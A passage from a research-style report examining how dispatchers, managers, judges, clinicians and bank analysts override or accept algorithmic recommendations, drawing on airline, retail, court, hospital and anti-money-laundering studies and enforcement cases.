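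An airline could combine these methods by interviewing dispatchers soon after a random sample of decisions and comparing their answers with the weather, fuel and traffic data from that moment. The sample should include accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Otherwise the airline would miss dispatchers who disagreed with a route but accepted it because they had no time to plan another, and dispatchers might learn to accept recommendations to avoid being questioned.

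## Acceptance records and field experiments in working organisations

Alaska Airlines has published an acceptance rate for Flyways, a route recommender that its dispatchers used on real flights. The airline tried the program, made by the start-up Air Space Intelligence, for six months before adopting it in 2021. According to Flying's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence*, Flyways found savings in distance and fuel on 64% of mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. If it made one recommendation for each of those flights, dispatchers changed the route of about 20% of mainline flights. The airline reported saving 480,000 gallons of fuel.

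### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

Kahn (2021), in *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time*, reports that dispatchers usually pick from a short menu of prepared routes, such as one from Seattle to Boston for days with a strong westerly wind. The A.I. system, Flyways, predicts the weather and the positions of other aircraft, and suggests a custom route when it predicts that one would use less fuel than the prepared route.

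Pasha Saleh, the airline's director of flight operations at the time, gave Kahn two reasons why dispatchers refused about two-thirds of the suggestions. Sometimes the program suggested a route towards a storm that it predicted would clear before the aircraft arrived, and the dispatcher preferred not to rely on that prediction. In other cases dispatchers knew that the FAA favoured certain routes and might reject the alternative. The airline could check the first kind of refusal afterwards from radar records of the storm, but it could learn whether the FAA would reject a route only by filing it.

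The acceptance rate doesn't measure the quality of the refused advice. Out of 1,000 recommendations, dispatchers would have refused 680. With the earlier figures of $400 for a needless detour and $20,000 for a diversion, refusing all 680 saves money if at least 14 of those flights would have diverted and loses money otherwise, but the log would look the same in both cases.

The fuel saving also lacks a comparison group. It depends on an estimate of what each flight would have burned without Flyways. Dispatchers might have found some of the better routes themselves, just as unaided pilots in the German diversion experiment often chose the airport the program would have recommended. The airline also ran its trial during the pandemic, when there was less traffic to avoid.

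Alaska told Rose (2026), for *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, that it was saving roughly a million gallons of fuel a year with Flyways. The trial saved almost the same number of gallons per year, though it covered only a small fraction of the normal schedule. A million gallons is about 0.13% of the 750 million the airline burned annually before the pandemic. In 2021 the airline had expected the saving to grow as flying recovered and more dispatchers used the program. Either most of that growth didn't happen or the airline calculated the two figures differently.

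Bret Peyton, who runs Alaska's network operations control, told Rose that it took a while to convince dispatchers that Flyways was an aid and wouldn't "run rogue". They came round fairly quickly once they saw results. But in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing a model's results made people less willing to use it. Dispatchers may have reacted differently because they saw results only for the routes they had accepted, which were probably the ones that looked safest.

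Peyton's account is also a manager's view of what dispatchers think. It includes no newer acceptance rate, so it doesn't show whether dispatchers accepted more recommendations as they got used to the program, as the airline expected in 2021. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, told Kahn that Flyways could easily explain its recommendations because it is built from separate modules, and that this would help dispatchers decide when to trust it. Peyton attributed dispatchers' trust to the program's results. Neither man cited a test of the explanations.

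### The FAA's SMART system

In June 2026 the FAA hired the same company to build software for all US airspace, under a 12-year contract worth $875 million (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes two linked programs. One estimates traffic and capacity across the country. The other, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), uses those estimates to recommend changes to schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

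SMART began operating on 21 September 2026 with flights at the three main airports around Washington and Baltimore. On 10 November the FAA extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle traffic between airports. In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, Pope (2026) reports that specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where managers decide whether to act on them.

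The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart. SMART has no authority over aircraft in flight, so the people who accept or refuse its advice are mainly traffic managers, who usually have more time than a controller resolving a conflict.

The FAA reports that in its first seven weeks SMART helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons each. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 14,400 gallons in all. The 180 are recommendations that people carried out, and calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number that specialists, the command centre or local managers turned down. The average saving also depends on the same kind of estimate as Alaska's. At the FAA's ratio of 80 gallons to 10 minutes,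 a million gallons corresponds to about 2,100 hours of flying, but Alaska reports saving tens of thousands of hours. The hours may be a total for several years, or the airline may count them differently.

Members of Congress objected to the speed of the rollout. On 9 October more than two dozen of them asked the FAA to suspend SMART until it answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight, including a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA expanded SMART nationwide 50 days after the launch, and Ryan notes that its announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. House Democrats separately asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that they complained in their letter that front-line safety staff had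 apparently had little or no input into its development. When a communications failure halted flights nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November, officials blamed ageing equipment and ruled out SMART (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

Air Space Intelligence also works with Delta and United. A dispatcher at one of its airline customers might therefore check a SMART reroute against a recommendation from the same company's airline software. If the two programs share data or methods, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

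### Outcomes that nobody observes

When someone overrides a recommendation, no one can observe what the recommended action would have produced. In bail decisions, for example, a court can find out whether a released defendant misses a hearing or commits another offence, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the selective label problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts.

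If a researcher fills the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, a judge's override could look worse than it was. The judge may have jailed some defendants because of something outside the records, such as a gang tattoo, and those defendants could be riskier than their records suggest.

Randomly assigning cases to judges partly solves the problem. Suppose a court assigns defendants at random to a lenient judge, who releases 90 in every 100, or a strict judge, who releases 70. Twelve of the defendants released by the lenient judge reoffend, compared with seven of those released by the strict judge. The two groups of defendants are alike on average, so the 20 extra releases account for the five extra reoffenders. The estimated reoffending rate is therefore 25% for defendants whom only the strict judge would have jailed, compared with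 10% for those the strict judge released.

The method assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. It also provides no information about the ten defendants in 100 whom even the lenient judge jails. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) ran simulations for such defendants under a range of assumptions about what the judges had seen.

A researcher who knows every outcome can still misjudge a decision by measuring the wrong one. A judge passing sentence may care about just punishment as well as reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this difficulty by studying bail in a place where judges were legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested. Flight planning has more than one goal, so a dispatcher who uses extra fuel to avoid turbulence will appear to have made a mistake if the airline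 measures only fuel.

### Blocking overrides at random

An employer can avoid much of the missing-outcome problem by randomly choosing which overrides take effect. It then observes the results of both the program's choices and the person's choices in groups of cases that are alike on average.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they increased it on products whose sales were still growing and reduced it on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for the tool to use, while a merchant may already know why demand is rising. If so, the retailer would do better to restrict overrides to growing products than to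 abolish them.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets each product's discount separately for each country. Category managers can then lower the price further but must apply the same discount in every country. They overrode about 7% of daily prices.

In both experiments, Zalando blocked overrides for randomly chosen groups of products and let them take effect for the others. In the first experiment the managers didn't know this was happening, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour. The company was cautious at first and blocked only overrides that it expected to do badly. It ranked overrides by comparing the profit margin it forecast at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price, and selected the worse half. The second experiment covered the whole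 range of about 650,000 products. The table shows the effect of blocking on products for which managers had proposed an override.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides blocked | Some of those in the worse half | Some of all those approved |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Change in price | +30% | +14% |
| Change in sales | −65% | −39% |
| Change in revenue | −60% | −38% |
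| Change in profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% rise in profit is probably less impressive than it looks. With overrides in place, half of these products made a profit and half made a loss, so the baseline profit may have been small. Two weeks is also a short time in fashion. Managers sometimes cut prices to clear surplus stock, and blocking a cut can raise profit now but leave the company with clothes it must sell for less later.

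The average result in the second experiment combines different effects for good and bad overrides. When Huelden and colleagues split the overrides at the middle of the predicted ranking, blocking the better half reduced profits. Blocking the worse half appeared to increase profits, but not by a statistically significant amount. The company could therefore predict fairly well, before any sales, which overrides were worth keeping.

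It's less clear why the better overrides worked. Category managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. Huelden and colleagues favour another explanation, based on the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Managers can exceed these limits. When the forecast also supports a manager's price, the override may succeed because the limit was too tight for that product. In that case, the manager is judging when to relax a rule, which may not require information that the algorithm lacks.

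### Changing the instructions or the display

Employers can also experiment with the recommendation and leave people free to refuse it. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. Workers departed from its instructions on 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing.

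Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure from an algorithm's instructions, both of which a log would record as overrides. In an information deviation, the worker uses information the algorithm lacks to find a better solution. A complexity deviation occurs when the instructions are hard to carry out as written, for example because the items fit the box only in one exact arrangement.

The team then wrote an algorithm that accounts for likely departures from its instructions, and Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, Sun and colleagues found that the share workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. This supports Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's argument that designers should plan for the actions people will actually take.

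The random assignment matters because awkward packages could both take longer and prompt workers to change boxes. Comparing packages with and without a change of box would then make the workers' changes look worse than they were. Comparing the two algorithms avoids this problem, but it only measures whether the new instructions work better. It doesn't show whether each worker was right to depart from the old ones.

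Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* examined what led managers at the fashion chain Zara to depart from a program's recommended clearance prices, and by how much, over seven clearance campaigns, as IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* describes. Managers followed few of the recommendations at first. They followed more after changes to the display, including the addition of a revenue figure, while the underlying optimisation stayed the same.

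The increase was small in countries where Zara owned the stores. Managers there had begun to consider the revenue measure before it appeared on the screen, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. This suggests that the display worked partly by directing attention to the program's objective. A manager who tries to sell all the stock will often choose a different price from a program designed to maximise revenue, even if both use the same estimate of demand.

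Higher adherence doesn't prove that the recommendations were better than the managers' own prices. Proving that requires a comparison, such as the controlled experiment Zara had run earlier to test its pricing model. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes the experiment, which covered all of Zara's Belgian and Irish stores in the 2008 autumn and winter season.

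### Judges and college advisers

Randomly blocking judges' decisions to see whether defendants reoffend would be unethical, so Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used the random assignment of bail cases to judges, and they trained models to predict each judge's decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some of the 62 judges in the study did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

The researchers then collected facts from the case reports that might explain why some judges outperformed the algorithm and others did worse. The judges who outperformed it were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups used information beyond the recommendation, but it improved only the first group's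 decisions. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers so few judges.

A randomised trial of a bail recommendation found no overall benefit. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it in about 70% of cases. Their rates of wrongly releasing and wrongly detaining people did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. The trial covered 1,891 cases, so it could have missed a modest effect.

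*Discretion in the Loop* studies college advisers using data from a randomised trial of 1,037 students at Georgia State University. About half received intensive advising, which combined automatic alerts, regular reviews of their degree plans and specially trained advisers. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher than that of students with ordinary advising. The trial tested the whole package, so it can't separate the advisers' contribution from the algorithm's. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial to show a significant benefit.

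To look for the advisers' contribution, the researchers paired students whose administrative records were nearly identical. They then randomly swapped the advisers' actions within each pair in the data and checked whether this weakened the link between the actions and the students' results. If advisers had acted only on the records, and their actions had no effect on students, swapping would make no difference. It did make a difference for five of 20 kinds of action, such as recommending a schedule. These five made up 67% of all advisers' actions, so the researchers estimated that about two-thirds of actions were plausibly targeted using information outside the records.

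The true share could be much lower, because the estimate counts every instance of an action that passed the test. An action can also pass when the adviser has no special knowledge. For example, students who plan to stay may be more likely to ask for a schedule. Three of the five actions were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers directed them at students in trouble. The researchers prove that records of actions and outcomes alone can never establish that an adviser used outside information well, since different causes can produce exactly the same data.

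For this reason they also read the advisers' notes. One student had a medical condition and couldn't walk long distances, so the adviser found classes in nearby buildings. The administrative data had no record of the condition. But an override rate can't be calculated from the notes, because the algorithm only flagged students at risk and advisers decided what to do.

### When discretion added value

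People seem to add the most when the program has little relevant data. The car-parts merchants did well with growing products, and *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern in forecasts at a large retailer. Managers there improved on the model when it had little historical data or when conditions were uncertain. They made forecasts worse when colleagues pressured them or when their incentives conflicted with accuracy. A dispatcher may know about a runway closure that the program has missed, but may also be under pressure to get a late flight out.

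Inconsistent judgement can cancel out the benefit of better information. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled each salesperson's own pricing at an aluminium retailer and gave the salesperson the model's recommendations. Profits rose, according to Huelden and colleagues. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly found that a model trained to predict judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime.

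These results qualify the case against building tools that imitate air traffic controllers, because a model of a controller's usual policy can leave out their lapses. The model also leaves out whatever the controller alone knows about the situation, so imitation works best when lapses do more harm than that knowledge does good. However, nobody has shown that controllers' inconsistency makes their solutions worse.

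Overrides can also introduce bias. In Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, race predicted departures from the algorithm's advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences. An employer that measures only the average result of overrides could miss such bias.

### From shops and warehouses to licensed work

The retail and warehouse studies are strongest as evidence about causes. They show that the same people can make both valuable and harmful overrides, and that an employer can sometimes tell in advance which overrides will be valuable. The size of the effects is unlikely to carry over to work such as flight dispatch. At Zalando an average product category contains about 39,000 products, which helps explain why managers set one discount for every country. A dispatcher with ten to twenty flights can consider each one separately.

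Shops can also judge a pricing policy fairly by its profit over thousands of products, because one price set too low loses little. In aviation, a rare accident could outweigh years of fuel savings, and a short trial would probably not detect the risk. Even if all 180 SMART reroutes went perfectly, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as one in 60. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the FAA would need about 300,000 reroutes without a serious problem.

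Zalando's remedy of blocking overrides it expects to do badly would conflict with a dispatcher's duty to refuse a flight they believe is unsafe. An airline could forecast how well an override will do and use that to ask for a second look, but not to impose the recommended route. A dispatcher also cannot relax a regulatory limit the way a category manager can exceed a limit on price changes.

An airline could still test Flyways by deciding at random whether to show dispatchers its recommendation when it finds a better route. The airline could then compare fuel burn, delays and diversions across all the flights in each group, including those where the dispatcher rejected the recommendation. This would supply the missing comparison group while leaving every decision with the dispatcher and captain.

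To also measure the quality of the refusals, the airline could choose at random between the recommended route and the one the dispatcher prefers, provided the dispatcher and the captain consider both safe. When the dispatcher thinks the recommended route is unsafe, the aircraft should not fly it, so the airline would have to estimate the outcome from later weather and traffic records. Those records could show whether a storm cleared in time, but not how the crew would have responded if it hadn't.

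## Override and acceptance in compliance checks

A dispatcher choosing a route usually has several legal options. In a compliance check, the operator decides whether, for example, a crew may fly, a payment may go through or a patient may receive a drug. Some checks apply an exact rule, and anyone with the same data can verify the result. Others rely on a risk score, and no one can tell from a single case whether the score was right.

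### Crews, payments and prescriptions

*Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025) explains that after a delay, the best plan for an aircraft may push its crew past their maximum duty hours. A solver can propose swapping crews or flying a crew in as passengers, according to *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025). If no crew can legally fly, the airline may have to cancel the flight.

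Suppose crews may work for up to 13 hours and must then rest for at least as long as they worked (both limits are invented). Crew A started at 06:00, and a delay has moved the end of its last flight from 17:00 to 20:00, so its duty would last 14 hours. The solver proposes crew B for that flight, which started at 10:00 and next works at 07:00 the following day. A crew scheduler can confirm with simple arithmetic that this is legal, because crew B would work for 10 hours and rest for 11.

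The check is exact only if the program uses the right rule and the right times. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* notes that earlier methods handled rest periods poorly, although European rules tie rest to the length of the preceding duty. A solver with a fixed nine-hour rest would let crew B start again at 05:00, an hour too early. The 20:00 finish is also only a forecast, and more than three further hours of delay would put crew B over the limit too. If several crews are legal, choosing between them takes more than arithmetic, because cost, fatigue and later flights have to be weighed against each other.

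In banking, monitoring software checks completed payments for suspicious activity. The *Coinbase Consent Order* (2023), an enforcement action by New York's financial regulator (NYDFS) against a cryptocurrency exchange, gives the example of a customer who usually trades small amounts and suddenly trades much larger ones. The threshold for an alert may be lower for customers with a high risk rating. An analyst then closes the alert or investigates further, and the bank may file a suspicious activity report with the government.

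Compliance checks involve both exact rules and judgement. US banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 for one person in a day. If a customer deposits $9,000 in the morning and $2,000 in the afternoon, the bank must report the deposits. Splitting up cash to avoid such a report is a crime called structuring, but identifying it requires a judgement about the customer's purpose. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, explains in guidance issued with the banking regulators that a transaction near $10,000 doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the rules.

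Sanctions screening also combines an absolute rule with a judgment of probability. Software compares the names and accounts on a payment with an official list and recommends blocking the payment if it finds a match. Paying a listed person is always prohibited, but the software can only estimate whether the John Smith on a payment is the one on the list, so its designer has to decide how close a match must be to raise an alert.

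Medication software checks each new order against the patient's record. It may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys, and suggest a different dose or drug. The prescriber changes the order or overrides the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu. If the record contains the patient's weight and test results, the software can verify that a dose exceeds a published maximum, but not that the lower dose would be better for this patient.

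### Fewer than one true alert in a hundred

False alarms outnumber true ones even more heavily when illicit payments are rarer than the one in 1,000 assumed earlier. Take one million transactions, of which 100 are illicit, and a system that flags 90% of the illicit ones and 1% of the rest:

true alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alerts that are true = 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

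Catching all 100 illicit transactions would raise the share of flagged transactions that are illicit to only 1.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%.

An analyst who reviews 20 of these alerts a day sees a real one about every six working days. Someone who closes them all unread is right 99.1% of the time and rarely hears about the mistakes, because criminals don't report payments that should have been stopped. Each quick closure saves time and appears to do no harm, so analysts learn to dismiss alerts.

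The bank may still want someone to read every alert. If a review always identifies an illicit payment, this is worthwhile whenever missing one costs more than about 112 reviews, or roughly $5,600 at $50 a review. A manager who judges analysts by the share of their closures that are correct would barely notice the difference between a careful analyst and one who closes alerts without reading them.

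Hospital researchers call the loss of attention to alerts "alert fatigue", but seldom measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure. A high override rate isn't enough to show fatigue, since prescribers may have good reasons to override. If they were just worn out, they would probably override every type of alert at similar rates. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

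### How often prescribers override alerts

Hospitals have published far more data on overrides than banks or airlines. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and estimated the rate at 90%. Rates vary so much between hospitals that neither average is a good predictor of the rate at another hospital.

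Whether the overrides were right varies even more. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, many of which had experts judge the overrides from patients' charts. The table shows the lowest and highest figures among the individual results they list. (The ranges in their abstract differ slightly.)

| Type of alert | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
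|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Prescribers seem to be right to override most allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, so these are good candidates for pruning. For interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate depends heavily on who set the criteria. In two studies of intensive care, both covering the second half of 2016, reviewers judged 0% of interaction overrides appropriate in one and 82% in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but this shows only that they applied the same criteria consistently. Under some criteria, an override also counted as appropriate if the clinician promised to monitor the patient, and the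 primary-care study described earlier found that clinicians kept only about a third of such promises.

Inappropriate overrides are less common in some hospitals but can account for much of the harm. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides*, reviewed 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. They found 2.74 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides, fewer than a fifth of the total, therefore accounted for more than half of the events. The study included no accepted alerts, so it can't show how many events the prescribers would have avoided by following the advice.

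In some settings, clinicians accept most alerts rather than override them. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, physicians in Saudi Arabia accepted between 71% and 78% of alerts, depending on the part of the hospital. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings (63%) that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers.

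Prescribers accepted 40% of the painkiller alerts when the patient's record showed earlier use of such drugs, and 96% when it didn't. They may have reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug, which is one of the most common reasons for overriding in Poly's review. If so, they weren't ignoring the alerts, though having tolerated a drug before doesn't prove that it is safe to continue. Patient history may also explain part of the variation between specialties. Emergency staff accepted 96% of the alerts and rheumatologists 43%, and rheumatologists' patients are more likely to have taken these painkillers for years.

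### Changes that cut needless alerts

Using more of the patient's record seems to help most. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US government review, describes a 2021 study by Shah and colleagues that ran two commercial programs on the same patients. The program that tailored its alerts to the patient's record raised 93% fewer alerts and was better at catching relevant problems. Hospitals can therefore sometimes reduce false alarms without missing more problems. In the base-rate example, changing the threshold on a fixed score to reduce false alarms would mean missing more problems, but new information can improve the score itself.

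Hospital staff also tended to quickly dismiss alerts that appeared during an unrelated task. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for one specific purpose and getting an alert about something else. Complaints are a poor measure of the problem. One participant in the same interviews reported no fatigue because the alerts were so unhelpful that staff had stopped relying on them.

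Making an alert harder to dismiss can change behaviour. The US government review reports two randomised trials of alerts about drugs that patients shouldn't take with warfarin, a blood thinner. Alerts that prescribers could easily dismiss didn't work, while alerts that nearly blocked the order cut the odds of prescribing the combination by 88%. But a near-block also obstructs prescribers who have a good reason to continue, and the review lists hard stops as a contributor to burnout. A near-block makes most sense where justified exceptions are rare.

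Removing alerts doesn't necessarily lower the override rate. The 2024 meta-analysis found that the rate was still high after hospitals greatly reduced the number of alerts. Suppose a hospital removes 800 of 1,000 alerts and prescribers still override 90% of those they see. They override 720 fewer alerts, but they also accept 80 fewer. The hospital needs to know whether any of those 80 would have prevented harm.

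A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides better evidence, because the units switched in random order to showing alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. After the switch, patients received 12% fewer of those combinations (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the result combines the effects of removing alerts for lower-risk combinations and introducing alerts for high-risk ones.

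Evidence that drug interaction alerts prevent injuries is weaker. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed prescribing but didn't significantly reduce the harms they targeted. The estimate is compatible with effects from a 44% fall in the odds of harm to a 34% rise, so the alerts could still have a worthwhile benefit. A hospital that got clinicians to accept more alerts without checking which ones were useful could fail to help patients at all.

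### What regulators have found in financial screening

No comparable body of research measures how often bank analysts override monitoring software. According to an industry paper hosted by Swift, the bank messaging network, data on the performance of transaction monitoring are "difficult to collate". Banks also can't easily calculate how many illicit payments they miss, because nobody knows the total. The best public evidence comes from enforcement cases, which show how checks fail but not how often.

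By late 2021, Coinbase had over 100,000 unreviewed alerts, and it hired more than a thousand contractors to "burn through" them. In April 2022 it told NYDFS that the backlog was gone. Three of the contractors had closed about 73,000 alerts between them. An audit firm then sampled their work, and more than half of the sample failed its quality check. For one contractor, 96% of 186 sampled alerts of one kind failed.

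An analyst can close a harmless alert for inadequate reasons, and Coinbase chose the three contractors for audit because it already had concerns about their work, so these failures don't mean that over half the payments were illicit. But NYDFS did find possible money laundering and drug trafficking among the neglected alerts. Coinbase also filed some suspicious activity reports more than six months after learning of the activity, although the law generally allows 30 days.

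The software had flagged these alerts as suspicious, so a log would record each careless closure as an override. If the software had recommended closing them, the log would record the same behaviour as acceptance.

### Defensive escalation and careless closing

An analyst who wrongly closes a case may hear about it years later, in an enforcement action. Coinbase, for example, had known of some of its problems since at least 2018, and the order against it came in January 2023. Needlessly escalating a case mostly just takes up the analyst's time. This imbalance should encourage defensive escalation, or passing a case on mainly to avoid blame.

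It can also have the opposite effect. Let q be the chance that a payment is illicit, R the cost to the analyst of a needless escalation, M the penalty if a wrongful closure comes to light, and s the chance that it does. An analyst who cares only about these costs escalates when

q > R/(R + sM).

The table uses invented costs and applies the rule to an average alert from the base-rate example, for which q is 0.9%.

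| Situation | R | s | M | Escalate if q is above | Average alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every wrongful closure comes to light | 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.1% | Escalate |
| One in 20 comes to light | 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 2.0% | Close |
| One in 20, with triple the penalty for closing against advice | 1 | 5% | 3,000 | 0.7% | Escalate |
| Every one comes to light, but a backlog makes escalation costly | 20 | 100% | 1,000 | 2.0% | Close |

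The same analyst could therefore escalate cases defensively when auditors are near and close them carelessly when a backlog builds up. The software's advice can encourage both habits. If it recommends escalation, closing the case exposes the analyst to extra blame, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. If it recommends closing, the analyst can save time by agreeing and point to the recommendation afterwards. Accepting the recommendation is then easiest in both cases, and some of those accepted without scrutiny will lead to needless escalations.

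In September 2025 John Hurley, the US Treasury under secretary responsible for financial intelligence, complained that banks' reports of little use often overwhelm law enforcement, according to Orrick's *Treasury’s Hurley favors a less burdensome, outcome-based compliance process* (2025). If banks escalate every case in the base-rate example, investigators receive all 10,089 and face the same temptation to skim them.

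FinCEN's guidance gives more specific evidence of over-compliance. In 2000 the bureau suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to read this as a requirement to review the customer again after each report. FinCEN has now clarified that no separate review is necessary and that banks needn't document a decision not to file. PYMNTS reports that the law firm WilmerHale saw this as an end to a culture of "defensive documentation".

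If analysts must justify closing a case in writing but not escalating it, they have a reason to escalate. However, filing a report also involves writing, so the net incentive isn't obvious. None of these sources gives the number of needless reports, and Hurley was arguing for lighter regulation. The evidence shows that over-reporting and careless closing are both real concerns, but not that fear of blame caused either.

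US regulators have proposed concentrating enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This change may soon provide a partial test of whether analysts escalate cases because they fear punishment for single mistakes. If they do, the number of borderline reports should fall. A fall could also mean that analysts had become less careful, so regulators would need to re-examine a random sample of closed cases as well as count reports.

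Needless escalation also burdens people other than the analyst. A customer whose payment matches a name on a sanctions list may wait days for the money while the bank investigates. A bank that measures only staff time and enforcement risk will tend to set its thresholds too low from that customer's point of view.

### Decisions drafted by language models

Developers are now using language models to draft analysts' decisions. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that proposes how to handle an anti-money-laundering (AML) alert and cites supporting evidence. It also identifies missing information that would change the recommendation, such as a document confirming where the money came from. This could help more than a longer justification, because an analyst who checks only the cited evidence can confirm that it is accurate, but not that it is complete.

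Other systems handle different parts of the job. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a system that searches the web for damaging news about a customer and produces a risk score. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) drafts suspicious activity reports, which investigators review and refine. If drafting a report becomes much cheaper, R in the formula above falls, which gives analysts more reason to escalate borderline cases.

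The order in which a draft presents its answer and evidence may influence the reviewer. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes an assistant for checking customers' identities and backgrounds. Its instructions require it to take facts only from a database, avoid speculation and point out missing information, which should make its answers easier to check. They also require a direct answer before the supporting details. Smith and colleagues concluded from the flight-planning experiments that an early recommendation can distort how people assess later evidence.

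Published evidence on how often reviewers in working compliance teams agree with such drafts is scarce, and a high agreement rate would be easy to misread. Suppose the model recommends escalating 5% of alerts and the analyst independently escalates 5% at random. They will agree on 90.5% of cases by chance alone:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

An agreement rate of 95% would then give a kappa of only (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Even a kappa of 1 would be uninformative if the analyst copied the draft.

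A bank could learn more by having some analysts decide before they see the draft, and by including past cases with known outcomes and a deliberately wrong recommendation. *AMLBench* (2026) could supply some of the material. It tests AI agents on real blockchain laundering cases. The agent starts from a few clues, chooses which transfers to look up and submits its findings. The benchmark measures only the agent's work, so a separate experiment would have to measure whether people notice the agent's mistakes.

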